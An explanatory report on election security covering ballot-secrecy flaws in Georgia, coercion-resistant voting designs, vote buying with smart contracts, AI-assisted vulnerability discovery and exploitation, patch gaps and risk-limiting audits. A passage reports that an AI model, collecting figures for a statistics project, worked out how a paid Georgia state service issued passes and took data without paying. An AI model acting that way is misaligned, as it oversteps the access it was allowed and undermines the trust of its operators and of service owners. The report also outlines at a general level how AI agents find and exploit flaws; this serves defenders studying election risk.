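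The voter's calculation depends on how accurate she believes the method is. A supervisor may frighten his staff by showing them a news report about the Georgia study, even if he has never handled a ballot record. In 2022, Crimmins and colleagues warned of "real or perceived threats of coercion" against the most vulnerable voters. Lutz replies that an exposed voter could simply deny it. Her denial might satisfy a court, but an employer who already wants to dismiss her doesn't need proof.

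The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no evidence that anyone had maliciously used the flaw in Georgia's voting system. Carolyn Roddy, a member of the state's election board, called coercion by relatives or bosses a "small thing" that wouldn't affect an election's outcome, according to CBS News' *Georgia voting flaw raises ballot secrecy concerns weeks before midterm elections*. She is probably right about statewide races, because a coercer would have to threaten so many people. But a woman who votes as her husband orders has lost her vote even if the winner would have been the same.

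### Georgia's response

Georgia restricted access to the data instead of repairing the scanners. The secretary of state's office told counties to forward certain records requests, and it planned to black out or withhold sensitive information. CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say* reports that the office was also working with a company to scramble ballot images and cast-vote records before release. Sterling said the new instructions should make it impossible to match voters to their ballots. Revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia, though the law deters public leaks more than private threats.

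If counties follow them, these measures stop a stranger from repeating Springer's work on new records, but they don't affect copies that people already have. Officials and contractors also keep access to the original files, and a local official has more power over a voter's daily life than a stranger does. Marilyn Marks, who runs the advocacy group Coalition for Good Governance, therefore argues that Georgia must stop recording the identifying information altogether.

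Georgia's election board rejected a rule to force the voting software update before the midterms, and later voted three to two for a resolution urging it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia election board urges voting software update over privacy* reports that the manufacturer had agreed to supply the software free, but that the secretary of state's office said it was at least $30 million short of the money needed.

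Another solution needed no new software. Marks suggested collecting the paper ballots in locked boxes, then shuffling and scanning them at a central office. Lutz says San Diego County already collects ballots in sealed bins and scans them centrally. The Republican National Committee and the state party similarly asked that poll workers shuffle ballots before scanning them. Board member Janelle King objected that counties might have to hire more workers and that ballots could fall out and go uncounted. The board adjourned without voting on the proposal, which would have taken effect days before early voting began.

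### Ballots marked at home

Sterling argued that mail ballots make it easier to buy or coerce votes. A coercer can stand over a mail voter as she fills in her ballot, then seal the envelope and post it himself, so he knows how she voted. The shuffle flaw mostly does not affect mail voters, according to Lutz, but they already vote without the protection of a booth.

Someone who coerces a voter filling in a postal ballot at home has to be there or have a helper there, which limits him to his own household or to places where he has helpers, such as a care home. A vote buyer could ask for a video of the voter marking and posting her ballot. Someone has to check each video, but AI could do much of that work. AI could also help a voter fake a video, which makes the evidence less valuable to the buyer.

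Matching ballots to public records is less certain, but one person can do it from anywhere, for a whole county, months after the election. In-person voting still needs protection despite the weakness of mail voting, because a woman whose husband controls the mail at home can vote freely at a polling place only if her ballot is secret there.

### Letting the voter deceive the coercer

With online voting, as with mail voting, nobody can guarantee that the voter is alone. Many online designs make coercion easier by giving her a receipt to check her vote, which a coercer can demand. Researchers first aimed for receipt-freeness, which means that a voter can't prove how she voted even if she wants to. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) explain in *TRIP* that this isn't enough, because a coercer can order a voter to cast an invalid vote, to abstain or to hand over her credential, the secret code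 with which she votes. Coercion resistance requires that the coercer can't tell whether she obeyed any such order, even if she is willing to help him.

In 2005 Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed fake credentials as a defence against coercion. Each voter has one real credential and can have several fakes that look exactly like it. If a coercer watches her vote, she uses a fake. If he demands her credential, she gives him a fake, and the system appears to accept every vote he casts with it. She casts her real vote at another time, when she is alone. Before counting, the system removes the votes cast with fakes without revealing which they were.

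The voter has to receive her real credential where the coercer can't watch. TRIP therefore replaces the private voting booth with a private registration booth. She identifies herself to an official, leaves her phone outside or at least agrees not to use it, and creates her credentials at a kiosk that prints codes on paper. She marks the real one in a way only she will recognise. She can then use it to vote from home in several elections.

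A dishonest kiosk could give a voter only fake credentials and keep the real one for someone else. To prevent this, TRIP uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the person taking part but gives her no way to convince anyone else. For a real credential, the kiosk prints a first code, she picks an envelope carrying a random number, and the kiosk then completes the proof. It can't complete a valid proof for a fake in that order. For a fake, she shows the envelope first, and the kiosk uses its number to construct a proof that looks just as valid, so her phone later accepts both. Only she knows the order in which the kiosk printed the codes, and she can't prove it to a coercer.

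### Can ordinary voters manage this?

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested the system on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston, all of whom registered and voted in a mock election. The researchers introduced 120 participants to fake credentials, and the other 30 used the system without fake credentials.

Of the 120 participants, 96% understood what fake credentials were for, and 53% said they would create some in a real election. But 10% voted with a fake credential by mistake, even though the researchers had told them to use the real one. Of all 150 participants, 87% created their credentials without help, and 83% both created and used them correctly. They gave the system a usability score of 70.4, slightly above an industry average of 68.

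About 22% of participants said they had experienced coercion or vote buying, or knew directly of a case. This group considered the system about as trustworthy as voting in person on paper. The figure isn't a rate of coercion, because several people can know of the same case and the sample consisted of passers-by who agreed to take part.

The 10% error rate is the main difficulty. A voter who picks the wrong credential gets no warning, because a warning would also tell a coercer that he was holding a fake. If 53% of the 100,000 voters in the example county created fakes and a tenth of them used the wrong credential, 5,300 votes would be lost. If both candidates' supporters lost votes at the same rate, A's lead would shrink only from 1,200 to about 1,140. If the losses fell mainly on older voters who favoured A, she could lose. Such a system could therefore do more harm than the coercion it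 prevents, unless coercion is common or better design makes mistakes much rarer. The real error rate could be higher, because participants in the test voted minutes after marking their credentials, while real voters would have to remember their mark for years.

Letting people vote again is a simpler defence against coercion. A voter obeys the coercer, then votes again in private, and only the last vote counts. Estonia uses this method for online voting. It fails if the coercer stays with the voter until voting closes or takes what the voter needs to vote again. The post on Freedom to Tinker describes a coercer who "helps" Estonians vote on the last day, then keeps their national identity cards until the election is over. A voter with a fake credential could hand that over instead, as long as she has hidden the real one.

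A system for repeat voting must also hide from the coercer that a second vote exists, while proving to everyone that it discarded the right votes. VoteAgain, a scheme published in 2020, tried to do this for large elections by adding dummy ballots that conceal how often each person voted. Thomas Haines and Johannes Müller showed in *How Not to VoteAgain* the same year that every security property the scheme claimed depended on trusting one of its authorities. If that authority was dishonest, VoteAgain was no safer than an election run by a single organisation that nobody could check. Haines and Müller considered this weakness too basic to the design for a small correction to remove.

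TRIP offers a last resort for a voter who can't hide even a piece of paper. She can delegate her real vote to a political party and leave the booth with only fake credentials. She loses control over the details of her ballot and has to trust the kiosk, but the coercer doesn't get her vote.

### Buying votes in online organisations

Some online organisations let members vote on how to spend shared funds, with one vote for each digital token they hold. The vote often appears on a public ledger beside the member's account, so a vote buyer can check how she voted even if the account doesn't show her name.

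A vote buyer can use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when set conditions are met. He deposits money and programs the contract to pay a fixed sum per token to any account that votes for his proposal. The buyer and seller don't have to trust each other to keep the deal, or even know who the other is, and the same contract can serve thousands of sellers.

Suppose an organisation has $5 million and 10 million voting tokens, and a proposal to send all the money to a vote buyer is losing by 400,000 tokens. Getting the holders of 200,001 tokens to switch sides, at five cents a token, would cost him about $10,000. If the proposal passes, each token loses its 50-cent share of the money, ten times what he paid for a vote. A small holder may still sell her vote because she expects it not to change the result. AI could help the buyer write the contract and advertise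 it, but his plan depends more on votes being public than on AI.

Encrypting votes doesn't prevent vote buying or coercion if members can still prove how they voted. Merino and colleagues warned in 2024 that receipts for online votes could let wealthy buyers purchase votes at scale through anonymously funded smart contracts. Fake credentials would undermine this trade, because a member could sell a buyer as many worthless credentials as the buyer would pay for. However, someone must register real people and make sure each gets only one real credential, which is difficult for an organisation that identifies its members only by their accounts.

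### Publishing ballots without exposing voters

The cast-vote records that exposed voters in Georgia are published partly so that citizens can add up the votes themselves and compare their totals with the official result. Crimmins and colleagues said in 2022 that their discovery was "not a reason to reduce transparency", and advised officials to clean the records before releasing them.

In 2022 the researchers told officials that for one common file format they could clean the records by simply deleting the identification numbers. In a 2024 paper they warned that this isn't reliable, because the order of the remaining records can sometimes reveal the deleted numbers. Officials must also shuffle the records properly, or replace the numbers with new random ones and sort the records by those. Replacing the numbers also preserves the link between each record and the image of its ballot. If officials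 delete the numbers instead, outsiders can't reliably match the two, so they can't check whether the scanner read a particular ballot correctly.

Dufort, Marks and a third voter sued over the same question on 13 November 2026. Georgia's counties send cast-vote records to VotingWorks, which helps with the state's post-election audit, and the plaintiffs asked a court to stop VotingWorks from accepting traceable files. According to Coalition for Good Governance, VotingWorks says that it removes an identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs argue in their complaint that this often leaves the records traceable. The plaintiffs also want the results checked, but the audit was creating more copies of the sensitive files.

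David Jefferson, a computer scientist, proposes in a comment under Springer's post that machines store ballots sorted by their contents, as a dictionary sorts words. The order would depend only on the votes, so nobody could use it to work out the order in which people voted, even with the source code. The machines would also have to stop attaching predictable numbers to the ballots.

Shuffling ballot records does not remove the risk to voters in small groups. John Brakey, who runs the election-transparency group AUDIT USA, cites a study of more than two million ballots from Maricopa County, Arizona. It found that publishing anonymous ballot records there would have revealed at least one choice for roughly 3,500 voters (0.17%), compared with about 1,000 (0.05%) under the county's existing practice of publishing totals. Most of the risk fell on provisional voters, people allowed to vote only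 in federal races, and those in very small or like-minded groups. Officials could protect many of them by merging small groups before publication.

Publishing a full record of each ballot also lets a voter make hers identifiable through her choices alone. If a ballot includes ten minor contests with three possible answers each, counting a blank, there are 59,049 ways to fill them in. A coercer can demand a certain vote for sheriff, assign each target a different combination of answers in the minor contests, and later check the published file for a ballot with both. Shuffling the records doesn't prevent this. Officials could break up the combinations by publishing each contest as a separate list, but outsiders could then no longer compare a whole ballot with its record.

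## Finding and exploiting flaws in election and governance software

Max Springer's coding agent put Georgia's ballots back in order by using a flaw that researchers had published almost four years earlier. Springer writes that a trained programmer would once have needed weeks or months to turn a paper like theirs into working code, and that this delay provided some protection in practice. Election offices that are slow to repair their systems have benefited from that delay.

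The agent in Georgia used a known flaw, one that somebody has already published, perhaps with a fix. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one the software's maker hasn't yet heard of, so no fix exists. Attackers have to find unknown flaws themselves, but for a known flaw they only need to find a target that hasn't installed the fix. Either way, they must then build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid.

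### How an AI agent searches for a flaw

Someone gives an AI agent a copy of a program, a way to run it and a goal, such as making it crash. The agent reads the code, starting with the places where the program accepts outside input, like an uploaded file or a name typed into a form. It then guesses at a mistake, for instance that the programmer never limited the length of the name, and tests the guess by entering a very long one. Usually the guess is wrong, and the agent tries another. Without the source code, it can work from the compiled program or from a website's responses. Human experts search in much the same way, but an agent's failed guesses take little time or money, and one person can run many agents at once.

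An agent may take these steps even if nobody asks it to look for a weakness. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI accessed Georgia voter data without permission*, Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, was gathering figures for a statistics project when it reached a Georgia state service that charges for access. The model used an archived copy of the website to work out how the service issues digital passes to visitors, then requested a pass and collected the figures without paying. The figures were aggregate totals, and according to AFP's *Anthropic's AI Model Accessed US Voter Data* (2026), the company says the model never got into the voter registration system.

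Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. A crash reveals a flaw, but the attacker still has to turn it into control of the machine, and modern software has several layers of protection against that. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that skill at exploitation worried them most when they tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The model could combine several small footholds into a complete attack.

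### What the 2026 tests measured

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reports that in testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

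Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their own software first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also ran the model on over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

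The same update reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing models. Finishing a range takes a series of steps, so the test measures more than the ability to find a single bug. In a real county office, though, staff might notice an intruder partway through and stop the attack.

Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. He may be right about the comparison, but that would hardly reassure an election office, because it would mean more people already have a model that finds flaws as well as Mythos does.

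Tests on known flaws are more relevant to equipment that goes years without an update. When a company publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changes point to the original flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models roughly what an attacker would have on the day a fix came out.

Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The first took just under an hour and the whole set about 12 hours, counting the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, built two with its safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview built another eight exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of those 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely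 to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of the 14. A county whose only technician installs the urgent fixes first and leaves the rest may be relying on ratings made with human attackers in mind.

These exploits were only part of an attack. The Firefox ones ran against a single browser component in isolation, and the Windows ones only help someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker would still need to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. But Xiao and colleagues argue that building the exploit used to be the hardest step to staff. In a 2020 analysis they cite, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

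AI hasn't sped up repairs nearly as much. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds to open-source projects, and to its knowledge the projects had fixed 97 of them, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). The company says many of the reports were recent and it probably missed some fixes, but also that several volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down. Businesses repairing their own code did better, using Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

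### Which election systems an attacker can reach

An attacker with a good exploit still needs a way to deliver it. The table starts with the systems that are easiest to reach.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | What an attack could do |
|---|---|---|
| Results website | An internet connection | Show false totals or go offline, which damages trust but changes no votes |
| Contract that carries out votes | An internet connection | Move the organisation's money, possibly without a valid vote |
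| Online voting server | An internet connection | Change votes, expose them or stop people from voting |
| Voter-registration database | An internet connection and a flaw or stolen password | Delay voters or turn them away |
| Electronic poll book | The polling place's network, or the service that supplies its voter list | Cause queues and delays at check-in |
| Election-management computer | An insider, an infected memory stick or a forgotten network connection | Change votes or totals across a county |
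| Offline scanner | The machine itself, or the computer that prepares its files | Produce false totals, although the paper ballots remain |

In most US counties, the systems anyone can reach over the internet don't hold votes, and the ones that count votes are supposed to be offline. This separation protects elections more than the quality of the software does, and attackers seem to have adapted to it. According to MeriTalk, in June 2026 the security firm Check Point saw no widespread attacks on voting systems but found fundraising platforms, websites and media channels more exposed. Check Point expected hackers to prefer cheap operations with a large psychological effect.

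Online voting and smart contracts lack this separation. A contract that pays out when members approve a proposal usually sits on a public ledger, where an attacker can copy it and have an AI agent test thousands of possible attacks on the copy. Nobody notices until the attacker uses a successful one on the real contract, and by then the money may be gone. A board that votes by a show of hands and then asks its bank to make a transfer relies on less code that could be attacked.

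Connections between systems can also undo the separation. *Critique of Networked Election Systems* (2025), a survey of published weaknesses in US election technology, estimates that these connections make the risk two to five times greater than if each part stood alone. The survey relied on public documents and tested no equipment, so these multipliers are informed guesses. It also catalogued 156 vulnerabilities in products from two manufacturers, which an attacker's AI agent could use as starting points.

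### Why a fix can take years

In September 2020 a federal court gave voters suing Georgia access to one of the touchscreen devices that the state's in-person voters use to mark their ballots. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tested it with Drew Springall of Auburn University. In about 12 person-weeks of work, they found vulnerabilities in nearly every part an attacker could reach. The worst would let someone who controlled a county's election-management computer infect every marking device in the county through the files that staff load onto the devices before each election. Halderman and Springall knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes.

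The manufacturer, Dominion, hired the research organisation MITRE, which called the attacks "operationally infeasible" on the assumption that outsiders couldn't get access to the equipment or its software. But in early 2021, insiders in at least one Georgia county had repeatedly let outsiders in, and copies of the software then circulated widely. Those copies matter more now because anyone who has one can let an AI agent search it for flaws at home for months, and would need access to a county's equipment only to exploit what the agent found.

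Halderman delivered the report in July 2021, and a court kept it secret. Dominion received it in December, when a judge ordered the parties to share it. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a short advisory in June 2022 listing nine flaws, and Dominion submitted corrected software for federal testing that October. The EAC certified this update, which also addresses the ballot-secrecy flaw, in March 2023, but Georgia still hadn't installed it by the November 2026 election.

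Certification took about five months of the more than five years in this case, though people often blame it for such delays. Dominion spent about ten months preparing the new version. The longest delay, over three and a half years so far, came after the fix was ready.

Certification slows down small changes. When Cisco stopped making a network switch used in the ClearVote vote-counting system, ClearVote's manufacturer needed EAC approval to use a newer model. Certified equipment can still have security flaws. The nine that CISA listed were in a component that the commission had certified, as the EAC (2022) acknowledged, and Halderman writes that the commission considered none of them a violation of its requirements. Congress has since required penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, before any voting system can be certified. According to an EAC memo (2026), the commission's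 programme already included such tests.

Halderman also wants the commission to withdraw certification from vulnerable versions once a fix exists, which would push states to install it. That power could be misused. In 2025 the commission began reviewing equipment that runs outdated commercial software, with the aim of decommissioning it. The advocacy group Free Speech For People (2025) feared that the commission was acting on President Trump's orders. A state whose machines lost certification shortly before an election would face much the same disruption as one whose machines had been attacked.

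### Known flaws in Puerto Rico's machines

In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked Mojave Research, a small security firm, to examine Dominion equipment from Puerto Rico's 2024 elections. The firm described its findings at a hacker convention in August 2026. According to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work*, the firm found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software on the system and exploited five. None were new, and fixes existed for all of them, in some cases well before the election. The firm also found reused passwords, disabled firewalls and badly implemented encryption.

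Active mobile-phone modems were perhaps the most troubling discovery, because they opened a route into software that was supposed to have no outside connection. Such modems can go unnoticed, so officials elsewhere should check their supposedly offline machines for outside connections.

Mojave said it found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses or altered votes. That doesn't prove nobody did, because Mojave had spent only about six weeks on the analysis and wanted another six months to a year to study the data. It had also examined only one system from one manufacturer in one territory. Mojave's chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, suspects that other manufacturers' machines have similar problems but hasn't tested enough of them to know.

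Officials had asked the firm to expand its team from about 10 people to about 60 and examine more equipment before the midterms. During that autumn's government shutdown, the firm received a stop-work order. Jason Wareham, its chief executive, believes one reason was his refusal to support claims that Trump had won the 2020 election. He has no direct proof that the White House ordered the work stopped, and the intelligence office says the contract ended because the firm had finished its analysis.

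As a result, a roughly 100-page report on known flaws went unpublished for about a year. Gulati said Liberty Vote, which had bought Dominion's election business, told Mojave it planned no changes before November 2026. Liberty Vote says it never received the report. Some researchers also worry that people will use real flaws as evidence for false claims of stolen elections (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues*, 2026). That is a reason to publish such findings carefully, but withholding them from the people who run the machines leaves the flaws unfixed.

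### A difference of degree?

The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that the threat from AI tools like Mythos differs "only in degree" from what officials already plan for. Foreign governments had skilled hackers long before AI. Since Russian hackers probed state systems in 2016, most states have protected their registration databases with stronger logins, monitoring and backups. Nearly all votes now have a paper record, up from three quarters in 2016. Some experts with access to Mythos said a human researcher could have found the flaws it found.

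This is convincing for Russia or China, but less so for an aggrieved local activist with $2,000. The Brennan Center accepts that amateurs could in theory do what once took a state. More attackers also strain defences that depend on people, because an office that can investigate two suspicious logins a week can't investigate two hundred. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, a newsletter post from before the midterms, was more pessimistic and urged officials to assume that hostile countries already had models like Mythos and would use them that year.

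Federal help was shrinking. In earlier elections CISA ran a war room that exchanged intelligence with state and local officials, but in 2026 it was largely absent, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Less than six weeks before the vote, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agency had published a security plan with guidance and resources for election officials. CISA had also revived some programmes, but state officials said this came too late to be useful, according to Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy*. A spokesperson said CISA still had the experts and tools to respond to attacks. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local government had not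 made up for the federal cuts.

Some officials had also stopped trusting CISA. Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that political appointees had asked the agency to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it. An official who suspects that the government is looking for evidence against her election will hesitate to invite it to inspect her network. The defence secretary did order military intelligence and cyber units in September to prioritise election security, but UA.News' *US elections 2026* says it is unclear how much this changed.

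### Did election offices get AI tools too?

The Brennan Center and *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* both urged Anthropic to extend Glasswing to election technology. Anthropic's May update on Glasswing mentions partners such as Cloudflare, Mozilla and Cisco but no election company, and neither Anthropic nor any voting-machine manufacturer seems to have announced before the midterms that a manufacturer had access. Manufacturers could have used models on general sale, which Anthropic says can already find large numbers of flaws, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

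At least one election agency has benefited from using AI to find software flaws. XBOW, a security company, used AI to find a flaw in a web application run by the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) that could have given an intruder almost complete control of a server. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* that the server had no connection to voting machines or voter rolls, but an intruder could have used it to get further into the agency's network. The company and the commission fixed the flaw well before the election. The fix was easier because the owner of an ordinary web application can change it without recertifying a voting system.

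### Intrusions in the November 2026 midterms

Nobody has reported a successful intrusion into the systems that recorded or counted votes in the midterms. In Washington State, a sharp rise in traffic temporarily took down the official map of ballot drop boxes. The secretary of state called it a cyberattack, according to KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026). Flooding a website with traffic doesn't require AI or a flaw in the site's software. About 72% of the state's voters return their ballots to drop boxes, so a longer outage could have delayed some ballots, but it couldn't have changed any votes.

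On election day, one election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). A state office also saw five spikes in traffic to its drop box locator. Chris Krebs, who ran CISA until Trump dismissed him in 2020, rated the election "as secure as any" in recent years. In KJZZ's *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026), he argues that attackers have learned how hard it is to hack an election and have turned to disinformation.

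That fits the public record so far, but Krebs was speaking the morning after the vote, and intruders can stay hidden for months. With CISA mostly absent, fewer people were collecting reports from thousands of local offices, so a lack of reports is less reassuring than in 2024. Still, an attack that changed enough votes to matter would have had to escape detection despite paper records that officials can count by hand.

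Ordinary faults caused more visible trouble. In Westchester County, New York, scanners stopped accepting ballots, and election workers had to store them for later counting. Some right-wing commentators called this a sign of fraud, although both congressional candidates in the area told voters not to be deterred (NPR, *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference*, 2026). *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes similar unfounded accusations after equipment problems in Florida. An attacker who only wants to damage trust could get the same reaction by making a few scanners fail.

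### Who gains more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models to search the same software for flaws. Which side benefits depends largely on the patch gap, the time between when a flaw is published and when its fix is installed on the systems in use. An attacker who builds an exploit within that time can use it until the fix is installed.

| System | Patch gap | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes one day |
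|---|---|---|---|
| Windows computers on Microsoft's automatic update service | about 11 days | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox fixes tested by Xiao and colleagues (median) | 19 days | 0 | 18 |
| A county website updated every two months (hypothetical) | 60 days | 30 | 59 |
| Georgia's marking devices, up to election day 2026 | 1,614 days | 1,584 | 1,613 |

The Firefox gap is measured only up to the release of the fix, so it assumes that people restart their browser promptly. AI makes the biggest difference to those who were already careful, because a gap of two or three weeks is no longer short enough. In Georgia, the exposure already lasted more than four years, and faster exploits add less than 2% to it. AI matters there because it lets more people build an exploit.

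The patch gap also determines whether finding flaws helps the defender. Suppose a voting system contains 100 serious unknown flaws. The manufacturer's AI finds 60 of them, and an attacker's AI, searching separately, also finds 60. By chance, about 36 flaws would be in both sets. If counties install fixes for everything the manufacturer found, the attacker has about 24 flaws left, compared with 60 if the manufacturer had never looked. But if the manufacturer publishes its fixes and counties don't install them, the attacker can work out the flaws from the fixes and use about 84.

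If the attacker and defender used similar models, they would probably find more of the same flaws, which helps a defender who installs fixes quickly. There is already some evidence of such overlap, since the security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In the example, if both sides found the same 60 flaws, installing the fixes promptly would leave the attacker with none. If the fixes were published but nobody installed them, he would still have his 60 but would learn of no new ones.

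AI can favour the defenders of registration databases and results websites, provided that someone has the time and money to act on what it finds. Manufacturers of voting machines have to be more careful, and can hold back technical details until a certified fix is ready. Meanwhile, counties can remove modems, replace reused passwords and keep election-management computers off other networks without waiting for new voting software, although changing a setting on certified equipment may need approval.

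Installing fixes faster can itself cause failures. The Westchester failure came from a program update made after staff had prepared and tested the equipment, according to KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues*. A hurried security fix could do the same, especially if an emergency exemption let it skip testing. In the last weeks before a vote, a county may be safer leaving a flaw alone if an attacker would need physical access to use it. The best time to search voting machines for flaws with AI is just after an election, when the manufacturer and the county have the most time to test and install any fixes.

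## Independent audit of counts, ballots and software

Georgia held its November 2026 election on devices with known flaws, and other places use machines whose flaws nobody has found yet. Officials can't postpone elections until the software is perfect, so they need a way to detect a wrong result even if an attacker controls the program that produced it.

### Evidence from outside the machine

*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still fail, but a failure that alters the outcome has to leave evidence that the software doesn't control.

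A paperless touchscreen machine is not software-independent. If it reports 812 votes for a candidate, officials can only check that total against records in the machine's own memory, and a corrupted program can make the two match. Paper ballots that voters have marked or checked provide separate evidence. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also use that evidence to correct the outcome without holding the election again.

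Testing voting machines can't replace auditing paper ballots. In parallel testing, officials set some machines aside on election day, enter known votes and check whether the totals match. A mismatch reveals a software fault but not whether it changed the outcome, and without paper the only remedy may be a new election. The test can also miss a fault. Rivest and Wack cite a machine that was supposed to store 10,000 votes but could store only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. A test with a few hundred votes would not have revealed the problem.

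NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* examined alternatives to paper records and found that each either amounted to a paper requirement or allowed undetectable errors in recording votes. Paper records aren't enough on their own, because someone has to check them. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that a voting system should produce enough evidence to convince reasonable observers that the reported outcome is right.

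### How a risk-limiting audit works

Counting every ballot by hand would provide that evidence, but it is slow, and a sample is usually enough. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, first described the risk-limiting audit in 2008. Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the largest possible chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome before it becomes final. With a 5% risk limit, if the announced winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the outcome. People often misread this limit as a 5% chance that the announced winner is wrong.

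The simplest widely used method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, published in 2012. For two candidates, let *s* be the reported winner's share of their combined votes and α the risk limit. The auditors keep a running number, *T*, and follow these steps:

1. Start with *T* = 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and read it. If it is for the reported winner, multiply *T* by 2*s*. If it is for the reported loser, multiply *T* by 2(1 − *s*).
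3. If *T* has reached 1/α, stop and accept the result.
4. If not, return the ballot and draw again. If the sample gets too large, count every ballot by hand and let that count decide.

Suppose the reported result is 55% to 45% and the risk limit is 5%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1, each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the auditors can stop when *T* reaches 20. If the first two ballots are for the winner and the third is for the loser, *T* goes from 1 to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.089. If the first 32 ballots were all for the winner, the audit could end there, but a real sample contains many ballots for the loser, so the audit takes much longer.

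*T* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the reported result is right. If the race was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply her money by 1.1 or by 0.9. The average is 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, a gambler who can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning one dollar into 20, however long she plays. If the reported winner lost, the game is worse than fair and her chance is even smaller. She can expect to reach 20 dollars only if the reported winner won.

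How long that takes depends on the margin. A formula in Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, gives an expected sample of about 608 ballots for a 55–45 result and about 60,000 for 50.5–49.5. *DiffSum* (2015) gives a shorter approximation, where *m* is the margin as a share of the votes and ln is the natural logarithm:

expected sample ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

The formula squares the margin, so a margin one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many ballots. It doesn't include the number of people who voted, so a 55–45 result needs about 608 ballots whether the contest covers a county or a whole country. Most statewide races are not very close, and Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots across 255 state-level presidential contests.

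Real audits usually need to check somewhat more ballots. BRAVO assumes that auditors check *T* after every ballot, but Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues write in *Minerva* that auditors draw ballots in large rounds, which makes the method less efficient. Stark adds that BRAVO can't benefit from sampling without replacement, in which auditors never draw the same ballot twice. Newer methods reduce both inefficiencies.

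### Comparing ballots with their records

BRAVO needs many ballots in a close race because each one gives little evidence of who won. In a 50.5–49.5 race, 49.5% of the ballots are for the loser even if the machines counted perfectly, so it takes a very large sample to tell a narrow win from a tie.

If the scanner produced a cast-vote record for each ballot, auditors can draw paper ballots and check whether each one matches its record. In the example county, A leads by 1,200 out of 100,000 votes. Changing one record from B to A adds two votes to A's lead, so if A didn't really win, at least 600 records, or 0.6% of the total, must be wrong. In that case, the chance of drawing about 500 ballots and finding no mismatch is at most about 5%. Halving the margin halves the minimum share of wrong records, so auditors need twice as many ballots, whereas BRAVO would need four times as many.

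The formula in Blom and colleagues gives slightly larger numbers because it allows for some harmless errors. The table uses a 5% risk limit and assumes the auditors find no errors.

| Reported result | Expected sample, reading ballots only | Expected sample, comparing ballots with records |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 608 | 66 |
| 50.6–49.4 (the example county) | about 41,700 | 549 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | 659 |

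In the example county, an audit that only reads ballots would take so long that officials might as well count every ballot, but two people could probably compare 549 ballots in a day or two.

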